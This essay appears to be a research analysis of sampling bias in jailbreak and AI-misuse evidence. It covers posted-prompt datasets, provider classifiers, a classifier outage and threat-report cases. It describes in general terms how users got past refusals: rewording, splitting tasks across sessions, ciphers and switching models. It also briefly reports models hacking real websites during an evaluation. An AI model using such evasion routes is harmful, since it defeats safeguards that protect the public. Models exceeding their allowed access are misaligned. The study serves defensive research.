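To form the families, the researchers measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn one prompt into another. They linked prompts whose similarity was above 0.5, and an algorithm then found densely linked groups. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140 families, so the total doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. But the grouping does depend on wording, so a prompt that somebody rewrote from scratch or translated would probably start a new family even though the trick was the same.

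The small prompt families, which make up over 90% of the total, reached two sources on average, through two accounts. The large ones reached seven sources, through 24 accounts, and lasted 208 days, about five times as long as the small ones. Shen and colleagues based their description of attack strategies on the 11 largest families. This is a reasonable way to handle 1,405 long texts, but it means the paper describes the strategies of prompts that spread widely and lasted.

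Survivorship bias arises when a study examines only the cases that lasted, even though the ones that disappeared may have been different. People usually assume that the best prompts last, since users copy what works. Shen and colleagues tested this on three versions of GPT-3.5 by comparing 55 prompts from the 11 largest families with 129 chosen at random from the rest. The table gives each group's average success rate, with the best single prompt's rate in brackets.

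| Version of GPT-3.5 | 11 largest families | Smaller families |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 69% (best 99.8%) | 64% (best 100%) |
| June 2023 | 67% (best 99.7%) | 61% (best 100%) |
| November 2023 | 10% (best 48%) | 16% (best 87%) |

The popular prompts had a small advantage until November, when OpenAI released a version that blocked most posted jailbreaks. After that, the obscure ones did better. Three prompts from the smaller families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. Comparing the best prompts is a little unfair, because a group of 129 is more likely to contain an exceptional one than a group of 55, but the obscure prompts also did better on average.

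The most likely reason for the reversal is that OpenAI could find the popular prompts as easily as the researchers could. The November version refused even a simple sum when it came with one of the blocked prompts, so the new safeguard was probably reacting to the prompt's text rather than the request. Researchers who study only the big families will therefore tend to study the jailbreaks closest to being blocked. Anyone trying to anticipate the next successful attack would learn more from the small families, though these take much longer to read.

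Survivorship also affects which prompts get collected, because those that stay online longer are more likely to be found. As an invented example, suppose people post 110 new jailbreaks a month on a website. Moderators or posters take down 100 of them after a week, and the other 10 stay up for 200 days. On a typical day, a researcher will find about 100 × 7 ÷ 30 = 23 of the short-lived prompts and 10 × 200 ÷ 30 = 67 of the long-lived ones. The long-lived prompts make up 9% of what people post but 74% of what the researcher sees. Archives that save posts soon after they appear reduce this problem, and Shen and colleagues used two of them for Reddit. For Discord, they could collect only the posts that were still there when they read the channels.

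### Are posted prompts the main attack vector?

Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that jailbreak prompts have emerged as "the main attack vector" for getting round safeguards. On one reading this is nearly true by definition, since they define a jailbreak prompt as one designed to get round them. But the paper is about prompts posted online, so many readers will take the sentence to mean that most people who jailbreak models use posted prompts.

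The collection can't support that claim because it contains only posted prompts. In the visibility formula, every route except posting, including private prompts and automated searches, has a visibility of zero. Posted prompts would therefore make up 100% of the collection even if only one real jailbreak in a hundred used them.

The paper gives reasons for paying attention to posted prompts, because anyone can find them, they work without further effort, and automated methods often start from them. These are good reasons to think that posted prompts matter, and they make it plausible that many people use them, but they don't show how many. Conversation logs come closer to providing a count. Exact copies of well-known prompts in WildChat show that at least some people paste them in, but those logs have their own sampling frame.

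Several findings hold despite the bias because they don't depend on proportions. Finding one working jailbreak is enough to show that they are freely available, and Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked that whole time, but average success rates were nearly identical on the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, so for months OpenAI's updates did little to stop posted prompts. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, and the best of them succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. Data from private servers that the researchers missed could add more working prompts but couldn't overturn these results.

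The estimate of how fast prompts spread is less reliable. Jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to reach the websites, but that average covers only those that got there. If a family of prompts was still only on Discord when the collection ended, its delay was too long to measure, and leaving it out makes the typical delay look too short.

### Whether later collections look anywhere else

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 448 jailbreak prompts into five categories and ten patterns, including role play and imaginary AI systems. Its findings resemble those of *Do Anything Now*, but the two collections share many sources, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Both teams used FlowGPT, JailbreakChat, r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTJailbreak and two Discord communities with the same names. Those six sources supplied 1,166 of Shen and colleagues'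 1,405 jailbreaks, or 83%. Yu and colleagues also used r/OpenAI, some code repositories and a few personal blogs, and they copied prompts out of screenshots by hand, which recovers some of what a search for standard layouts would miss.

Yu and colleagues also excluded prompts with negative votes, because they took a low rating to mean that a prompt didn't work. They limited the study to prompts that read as natural language, which rules out the apparent nonsense strings that some automated searches produce. A failed prompt may still be useful to an attacker. In a separate experiment, the researchers had an AI system rework 766 failed prompts, and 729 of them then succeeded.

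For the same paper, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks. Even inexperienced participants succeeded, and some people used patterns missing from the 448 posted prompts. This is unusually direct evidence that the forums lack some methods. People with more time and a stronger motive than these volunteers can presumably also invent methods that a search of the main forums wouldn't find.

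Researchers cannot easily check, prompt by prompt, how much the two collections overlap. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) notes that the 448 examples come without metadata, which they would need to match the examples by source and date.

Newer datasets often reuse the old ones:

- Piet and colleagues have 3,900 jailbreaks, of which about 900 come from Shen and colleagues' data. The other 3,000 are random draws from just 76 JailbreakChat prompts, weighted by users' votes to imitate what people might have used each day.
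- *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) takes in the 1,405 jailbreaks and the 13,735 ordinary prompts whole.
- JailbreakDB, the dataset that accompanies *SoK*, holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but its makers pooled data that other researchers had already released.

*RTPB2026*, published in May 2026, mixes posted prompts with prompts that its makers wrote themselves. Its instructions tell researchers to search public repositories, forums and jailbreak subreddits, which are much the same kinds of places that earlier collections drew on. Its description gives no counts, but each entry records a date and a source, so an outsider could separate the two kinds of prompt and check for overlap.

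Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) used different sources in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combining 2.2 million conversations from chatbot logs, a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations, and two public attack exercises at the hacker conference DEF CON. Whole conversations are an improvement on single prompts. The researchers found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and concluded that users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication.

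Creo and colleagues' method would probably have produced that result even if some users were very sophisticated. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak only when software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic. If an attacker disguised a request in neutral language, the conversation would fail the first condition and go into the "normal" group, so the most careful jailbreaks would become part of the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist and that their data reflect only what users tried during the study period.

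*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) shows how much the mix of methods can change with the source. Its 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and academic papers. Nineteen of them used ciphers to hide the request and the answer. From their descriptions, none of Shen and colleagues' 11 main families appears to rely mainly on ciphers. The two sets are years apart, and the later one consists largely of attacks by experienced people on newer safeguards, so neither can represent what ordinary users do today.

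The forums that supplied the earlier collections are also disappearing. JailbreakChat stopped adding prompts in 2023, and Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Those two sources had supplied 304 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' dataset. The social network X also announced terms that prohibit jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. Shen and colleagues planned to update their dataset twice a year, but OpenTrain, a site that tracks the code behind research papers, lists its last change as December 2024. A team that repeated the study today with the same sources would find fewer posted prompts, even if people were sharing just as many elsewhere.

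## What providers can detect on their own systems

A provider can see what people type into its models and what the models reply, which forum researchers can't. It may therefore notice private prompts and automated searches that nobody posts. It still finds only some of them, because jailbreaks are a small part of a huge amount of ordinary traffic and attackers do much of their work elsewhere.

Providers find jailbreaks mainly by using classifiers to check requests and replies as they pass through, having staff or software review stored traffic, investigating suspicious accounts, and receiving tips from outsiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists versions of all four among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also searches for universal jailbreaks that are already widely available.

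In February the full set of protections applied to Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Claude Sonnet 4 had less extensive protections, such as training to refuse harmful requests and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Someone who jailbroke Sonnet 4 would probably have left fewer traces, so a company's ability to detect jailbreaks can differ between its models.

### Classifiers and recall

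Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches. If people carry out 1,000 jailbreaks and a classifier flags 600 of them, its recall is 60%. The provider can count the 600 but not the 400 it missed, so it can't calculate recall from its flags alone. It can test the classifier on jailbreaks it already has, but a classifier trained on known attacks tends to do best on attacks that resemble them.

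False alarms make recall lower for some jailbreak routes than for others. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million conversations, including 600 jailbreaks with copied prompts and 400 with private ones. It can set its classifier to flag anything slightly suspicious, or only conversations it scores as very likely jailbreaks.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Copied prompts caught | 570 of 600 | 480 of 600 |
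| Private prompts caught | 320 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 100 |
| Flags that are real jailbreaks | 8% | 85% |
| Copied prompts' share of the jailbreaks caught | 64% | 86% |

At the sensitive setting, the classifier catches most jailbreaks, both copied and newly worded, but staff would have to read about 11 false alarms for every real case, and automatic blocking would wrongly block thousands of innocent users. The strict setting is much more practical, but it makes copied prompts look like 86% of jailbreaks when they are 60%, because the classifier gives lower scores to unfamiliar wording and so misses more of those cases.

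Real figures from another kind of abuse are ambiguous in the same way. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the American organisation that collects them. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from matching uploads against files that investigators had already catalogued, and 2,018 (13%) came from a classifier for new material. Most of the material may have been old, or matching may catch a much larger share of old material than the classifier does of new material.

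Providers should be able to detect automated searches for jailbreaks more easily than researchers who study forums can. A program that tries hundreds of wordings from one account sends a burst of similar requests, most of which the model refuses. But an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, or do the trial and error on a different model and bring over only the finished prompt. The provider's records would therefore overrepresent searches by less careful attackers.

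### Reviewing stored traffic

Providers can review past conversations using what they have since learned about jailbreaks. Review software can analyze whole conversations, which helps detect requests spread over many messages, and it can spend more time on each conversation than a classifier that has to run while the user waits.

A provider can review only the conversations it has kept. Suppose, for example, that it keeps them for 30 days and learns about a jailbreak prompt when it appears on a prompt-sharing website. In the collection by Shen and colleagues, jailbreaks took 23 days on average to reach such a site, so a review would usually cover a prompt's use from the beginning. The "Anarchy" family took 109 days, so the provider would have no record of the first 79. Short retention therefore loses the most history for prompts that people kept private the longest. If a customer's contract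 rules out storage, the provider has no conversations from that customer to review later.

Stored transcripts proved important in a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, drawing on a later edition of the company's risk report. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the same figures, but both outlets rely on Anthropic's account, so they don't confirm each other.

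The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Two safeguards provide much less protection when one fault can disable both. If two detectors have 60% and 50% recall and fail independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases, for a combined recall of 80%. When a single switch turns off both, the combined recall is zero. The raw transcripts were still saved because storing them did not depend on that setting.

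Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The results were:

- It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system.
- Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.
- The other 62 had no such explanation.

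Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations whose purpose could have been harmless or harmful, but no clearly concerning misuse.

About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from staff or testers, so the number of flags would have been a very poor estimate of misuse. The review is good evidence that contractors weren't misusing the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence that no single careful person was.

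First, nobody knows what share of the harmful exchanges the re-scan caught. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, and it might have missed well-disguised requests. Checking a small sample of the unflagged traffic by hand wouldn't settle this. If staff read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 133,000 exchanges.

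Staff also read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. If those 30 came from the 378 flagged ones and none was harmful, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role would have been in the group that staff checked least.

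Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. The Next Web notes that the trust that can order an outside review of the report had not requested one.

The gap already existed in February, when Anthropic published its list of protections. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in that edition, and it has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. A provider may therefore describe accurately how its detectors work and still overstate how much of the traffic they cover.

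### Tips and investigations

In April 2026, a tip from an outsider led Anthropic to confirm another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. This was unauthorised access, which needn't involve a jailbreak, but it shows that a provider can take weeks to learn of a problem even if it then responds quickly.

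An outside event can also prompt a provider to check its own records. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large review that followed events at OpenAI. Although models, not users, did the hacking, this case is a reason to doubt that a company would promptly notice rare misuse just because it has the logs.

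Providers receive tips only when someone other than the user knows about the jailbreak. Anyone who reads a forum can report a prompt posted there, and the owner of a stolen API key may notice unexpected charges. When someone uses a private prompt on their own account, nobody else has a reason to complain, at least until harm follows.

Investigators can go further than a tip, but they too tend to begin with a clue from outside the chat. Since February 2024 OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October of that year, mentions several such clues:

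- Some Russian-speaking users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups.
- Somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information.
- A group of Korean-language accounts overlapped with activity that the security company Trellix had already described.
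- Anthropic's published account of an influence operation allowed OpenAI to link it to people whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before.

Human investigators probably find a fairly large share of the groups that security companies already follow, but only a small share of people nobody has heard of. They are also more likely to find larger operations, because they can rarely justify spending days on one unusual conversation.

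Investigators can also link accounts that look ordinary individually. Most of the Korean-language accounts were active in narrow time windows, and each seemed to have its own job, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension. A classifier that judged each account separately would have labeled much of the work as routine programming. Because the work was divided this way, a count of accounts would also make the group look like many small users.

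### Requests that look innocent

The hardest cases for any of these methods are requests that are harmful only because of what the user does next. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and gives translating texts, modifying code and creating a website as examples. In the October 2025 cyber cases, its models refused openly malicious requests. The users mostly made requests that were innocuous in themselves and probably used the results for attacks elsewhere.

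One Russian-speaking developer couldn't get ChatGPT to write malicious software directly, so they asked for pieces of code and probably assembled them afterwards. It is unclear whether this is a jailbreak. ChatGPT would have given any user the individual pieces, but together they amounted to help it had refused to give when asked directly, which fits the definition of a jailbreak as a series of inputs. A provider would count no jailbreaks here if it judged each request alone, but might count one if it judged the series.

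OpenAI says that it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than relying on isolated exchanges. This is sensible, but a provider needs enough traffic to see a pattern. The Russian-speaking developer used a small number of accounts and kept returning to the same code across conversations. Someone who asked each of five providers for one piece of the code would give none of them much evidence.

OpenAI's finding that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests covers only the accounts it detected. A malicious request worded well enough to fool both the model and the detectors would be missing from the cases OpenAI examined. OpenAI also couldn't verify what users did off its platform, so it couldn't tell how much its models' help had mattered.

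Differences in how openly people behave can distort even simple comparisons. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. Scammers have a reason to hide their purpose, while people asking whether a suspicious message is a scam do not. If OpenAI caught every attempt to identify a scam but only half of the attempts to run one, a measured ratio of 3 to 1 would mean a true ratio of 1.5 to 1.

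Influence operations also use AI for routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove links and format data for worksheets. These requests contain no forbidden content for a model to refuse or a classifier to detect, so they require no jailbreak.

### Work split between models and sellers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that people may use different AI models at different points in an operation. One of its cases concerned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. WTOP's *OpenAI descubre una operación global de intimidación china* (2026) reports that the user kept a diary in ChatGPT of a campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad. The campaign apparently involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, and much of its content came from other tools.

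The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. In late October 2025, when she took office, hashtags attacking her appeared on a forum popular with Japanese graphic artists. The hashtags don't prove that the user got the plan from another model, since people can run smear campaigns without AI, but they show how little a provider can learn from a refusal about what happened next. OpenAI knew about the campaign, but if the user had jailbroken a rival's model, only the rival would have had a record of the jailbreak, and it might not have known about the campaign.

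The user was visible to OpenAI for a reason unrelated to ChatGPT's refusal. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's investigators compared the reports with events online and found, for example, that false rumours of a dissident's death had circulated in 2023, as the user had described.

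Customers can often reach a model through a cloud company as well as directly from its developer, and the developer may not see misuse on the cloud company's service. Anthropic describes its child-safety detection as covering its "first-party services", and Guru and colleagues based the risk scores in their study of banned accounts on activity in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Anthropic's own programming interface. Misuse through a cloud company may therefore be missing from both. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft found and investigated the abuse on its own service. Someone banned by one seller may also be able to start again with another that has no record of the earlier behaviour.

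### The operators who wrote everything down

OpenAI's October 2026 report has the clearest example of attackers making themselves visible. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation that was trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and less often to generate fake material. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told the station that this shortcut had helped get them caught.

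An operation that wrote its reports by hand, or with a model on its own computers, would have been much harder to find. Operations that keep records in ChatGPT are therefore likely to be over-represented among the cases OpenAI knows about. Anyone who uses these cases to learn how influence operations use AI could overestimate how common this record-keeping is.

The reports were also unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* notes that OpenAI couldn't corroborate all the claims in them, and that the operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for even if they hadn't been involved. Operators have reason to impress their bosses, so a provider that took the reports at face value would overestimate what the operation had achieved. OpenAI did find outside evidence for some of the claims, including a public response from a member of the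 European Parliament to a staged school event in Peru.

Much of the operation's work left no trace in ChatGPT. It ran a fake research centre that recruited local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, to interview experts and write much of its published material (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia.

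The same report describes an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI described it. OpenAI may have known about it for part of that time, or the operators may have begun using ChatGPT after the first articles appeared. Even so, a timeline based on when providers announce cases could place the start of such activity more than a year too late.

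### The 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues covers 832 accounts banned from March 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic found them through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations, so the study excludes accounts those methods missed.

The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably affected which kinds of misuse appear in the study. Four-fifths of the people in it misused Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on the user's computer. A long programming session leaves far more detail than a single question, so some of that 80% may reflect how easy the accounts were to classify. The study's 832 accounts in a year are also clearly a small part of what Anthropic acts on. The company received about 52,000 appeals against bans of every kind in the second half of 2025 alone and overturned about 1,700 of the bans, though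 most of the appeals presumably had nothing to do with hacking.

The study records hacking techniques, not jailbreak routes. Its most common category, "defense evasion", which 84.4% of the accounts used, means hiding from the victim's security software, though a reader could easily mistake it for getting around Claude's safeguards.

### Is the rise in risk real?

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, but this rise depends on how Guru and colleagues calculated the risk scores. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

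The visibility formula shows how much of the rise better detection could explain. Let p be the true share of riskier accounts (medium risk or above), and let v₁ and v₂ be the chances that a riskier account and a low-risk account enter the sample. The sample contains riskier and low-risk accounts in the ratio p·v₁ to (1 − p)·v₂, so:

observed odds = true odds × (v₁ ÷ v₂)

Odds are the share of riskier accounts divided by the share of low-risk ones. They rose from 0.50 (33.5 ÷ 66.5) in the first half to 1.28 (56.1 ÷ 43.9) in the second, a factor of 2.54. If the true odds stayed the same, v₁ ÷ v₂ must have risen by that factor.

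Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 people misused Claude for hacking in each half, 400 of them riskier and 1,600 low-risk, and that 10% of the low-risk accounts entered the sample both times. In the first half, 20% of the riskier accounts entered, so they made up 80 of the 240 accounts in the sample, or 33%. In the second half, detection improved and 51% of the riskier accounts entered, so they made up 204 of 364, or 56%, even though the population hadn't changed.

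The factor of 2.54 could come from detecting fewer low-risk accounts rather than more of the riskier ones. If the visibility of riskier accounts had stayed at 20% while that of low-risk accounts fell from 10% to 4%, the sample would have contained 80 riskier accounts and 64 low-risk ones, so the riskier share would also have been 56%. This could happen if investigators became busier and wrote up fewer minor cases in enough detail to classify.

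Smaller changes in visibility would explain part of the rise. The next table shows what the true share in the second half would be for different increases in v₁ ÷ v₂, assuming the first-half figure of 33.5% was accurate.

| Increase in the relative visibility of riskier accounts | True share in the second half |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| 1.5 times | 46.0% |
| 2 times | 39.0% |
| 2.54 times | 33.5% |
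| 3 times | 29.9% |

So a doubling would leave a real rise of only 5.5 percentage points, and a tripling would mean that the true share had fallen.

Detection could also have affected the scores directly, because they are based partly on Anthropic's classifiers. If the classifiers improved during the year and each account was scored with the version in use at the time, the same behaviour would have scored higher later in the year. Many accounts may also have been close to the line between low and medium risk, so a small change in scores could have moved many of them across it.

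Guru and colleagues' main reason for thinking that behaviour also changed is the growth in work inside networks, which only a small group of high-risk users had previously done. People with low or medium skill began using Claude during live attacks as well as to prepare for them. Account discovery (finding valid accounts on a compromised network) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

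These changes are all in the direction that a real shift would produce. One other explanation, that Anthropic simply recorded more about each account as the year went on, seems unlikely because the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 shows that at least one group was using Claude for most stages of an attack.

But the technique changes are small next to a 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network, and only 54 accounts used Claude for it all year. If the two halves of the year had equal numbers of accounts, the second had about 94 more at medium risk or above. Lateral movement could explain at most 54 of those, and only if all 54 accounts came in the second half.

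Some real increase seems likely, since Claude became better at long technical tasks during the year and attackers had an obvious reason to use it for them. The study can't show whether the increase was 5 percentage points or 20. It gives even weaker support to the claim by Guru and colleagues that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, because a company can ban more accounts simply by looking harder.

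Anthropic could test the trend by running one fixed set of classifiers over whatever traffic it still has from both halves of the year. Otherwise the next comparison will be harder to interpret, because Anthropic has used the results to update its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. That update should make riskier accounts more visible in next year's data even if nobody's behaviour changes.

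## What providers choose to publish

A provider that detects misuse still has to decide whether to tell the public and how much to say. Most companies do this in the provider reports described earlier, often called threat reports. OpenAI reported about 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. At that pace, the number of reported cases probably depends more on how many a team can investigate and write up than on how much misuse there is.

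### Reasons to publish and reasons to hold back

In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI gave transparency as its reason for publishing, and in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) it cited support for governments and other companies. Publishing can provide that support directly. For example, when Anthropic found that a French advertising agency was running about 70 fake news sites, it published an identifier that ties the sites to one hosting account, so other companies could find them.

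But companies can also warn each other privately, so a provider can protect other companies without telling the public anything. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan user who was mass-producing political tweets, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. In a fake dating app case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google the app publishers' identities but left them out of its report.

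Publication might also deter people. A company can lose customers when it is named, and Anthropic named the French agency and an Istanbul firm that sold an election-manipulation platform. Publication probably deters people less when they can return under another name. Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and they regained access within days.

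Publishing a report can help a company's reputation by showing that it is watching for misuse, or hurt it by showing that people misused its product. OpenAI put a reassuring finding at the top of its May 2024 report, that the operations had gained no significant audience through its services. Bloomberg Government's headline on the February 2026 report was about ChatGPT refusing to help. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude and argues that companies should offer the most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users. A company has more reason to publish cases that support its position, though the accusations may be true and the argument sound. Anthropic also published embarrassing cases, including one in which Claude helped a Chinese security office over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

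A company may also hold a case back because naming the wrong person could lead to a lawsuit, or because publishing would warn suspects it is still investigating. Recent and unfinished cases are therefore more likely to be missing. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries and pathogens because the people involved were working scientists who might have meant no harm.

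The risk of teaching the method matters most for evidence about jailbreaks. Attackers can use a working prompt as soon as it is published, but they gain much less from a general description such as "the user split the task into parts". Providers usually publish the general description, so a public case may not show how the jailbreak worked in detail.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical ones.

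When providers choose cases for novelty, the first person to use a technique is more likely to get into a report than the hundredth. Common methods will therefore be under-represented, and misuse will seem to change faster than it does. Anthropic says that most of the cyber operations it describes relied on AI to carry out or coordinate the attacks, beyond answering questions. Because Anthropic hand-picked the cases, this could be true even if such operations made up only 1% of the hacking on Claude, as long as Anthropic found them the most interesting.

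Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. This may be because their safeguards are stronger, but Fable 5 was released only in 2026 and Mythos isn't open to the general public, so fewer people had a chance to misuse them.

Anthropic gives one figure from a systematic search. It looked at 30 days of biology work by users linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and counted about 35 separate projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't say how many had this potential.

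The figure of 35 is easy to misread. Scripps News, carrying a CNN story, reported roughly 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" but left out the remark that most were ordinary science. Multiplying 35 by 12 wouldn't give a yearly total, because a project that lasts a year would appear in every 30-day search. The search also covered only users whom Anthropic had linked to certain states, so it can't show how common such research is among everyone else.

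Intent is uncertain even in the five biology cases that Anthropic describes at length. One began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anyone counting cases of "biological misuse" would have to guess whether to include this one.

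### How users got past refusals

Anthropic describes 36 cases outside the distillation section. The table sorts them by whether Anthropic says how the users got past Claude's refusals or avoided triggering them.

| Harm area | Anthropic describes a method | Anthropic describes none |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | – | Russian espionage; ShinyHunters data thieves; students in Hunan; thieves targeting AI vendors; French-speaking hacktivist |
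| Influence operations | Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic; Malaysian election platform | French agency; Russian state media; Iranian state bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; Iranian opposition group; Kenyan tweets; United Arab Emirates campaign |
| Surveillance | Chinese police and security offices; Iranian phishing and spyware | Persian Gulf profiling platform; Chinese recruitment in Syria; Chinese religious-affairs desk; Chinese "public opinion" contractor; Iranian browser extension; Mali phone interception; Iranian profiling of Israelis; Iranian tracking of US ships |
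| Conventional weapons | Rockets in Yemen | Chinese anti-torpedo system; Russian drone swarm; Chinese electronic warfare; Russian procurement; Chinese research on microwave weapons |
| Biology | Chikungunya platform; bird flu | Orthopoxviruses; venoms; toxins |
| Scams | Dating apps | – |

That makes 8 cases with a method and 28 without, though some of these classifications are debatable. Anthropic says in general terms that the people in all four weapons-development cases split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose, but gives details only for the Yemen case. Counting the other three would raise the number with a method to 11.

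The methods are familiar. In the Central African case, Claude objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring radio staff, so the user renamed the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scheme. The Malaysian platform's developers also softened their wording after refusals. Claude refused to help a Chinese user with a report on "stability maintenance". The user tried again, and Claude suggested which ten citizens to target. Anthropic doesn't say what the user changed.

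An Iranian user divided a phishing and spyware project into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused "nine out of ten" openly malicious requests but did worse when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. It's unclear whether "nine out of ten" means nine of exactly ten requests or 90% of a larger number. If there were only ten, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%.

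Both biology methods involved switching models. The chikungunya platform sent the questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and the bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models, which had looser safeguards. The dating-app company hid its purpose so well that Claude had little reason to refuse. Its instructions looked like an ordinary role-play app's, and no single exchange showed that customers were paying to talk to what they thought were real people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for the company in two weeks.

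Some of the 28 other cases probably involved no jailbreak. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to let through most requests like those in the venom and toxin cases, and the Russian procurement requests looked mundane individually. In other cases, Anthropic may have left out a jailbreak. The cyber section is the most puzzling because it describes users who had Claude help build exploits, steal passwords and move through victims' networks, but doesn't explain why the safeguards allowed this. Readers can't tell whether the users fooled Claude or whether the older models simply complied.

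None of the eight methods is a jailbreak prompt copied from a forum, whereas collections of posted prompts consist entirely of copied and copyable prompts. Neither figure is much help in estimating the true share of such prompts, since a user who pasted in a famous one would hardly count as notable or novel.

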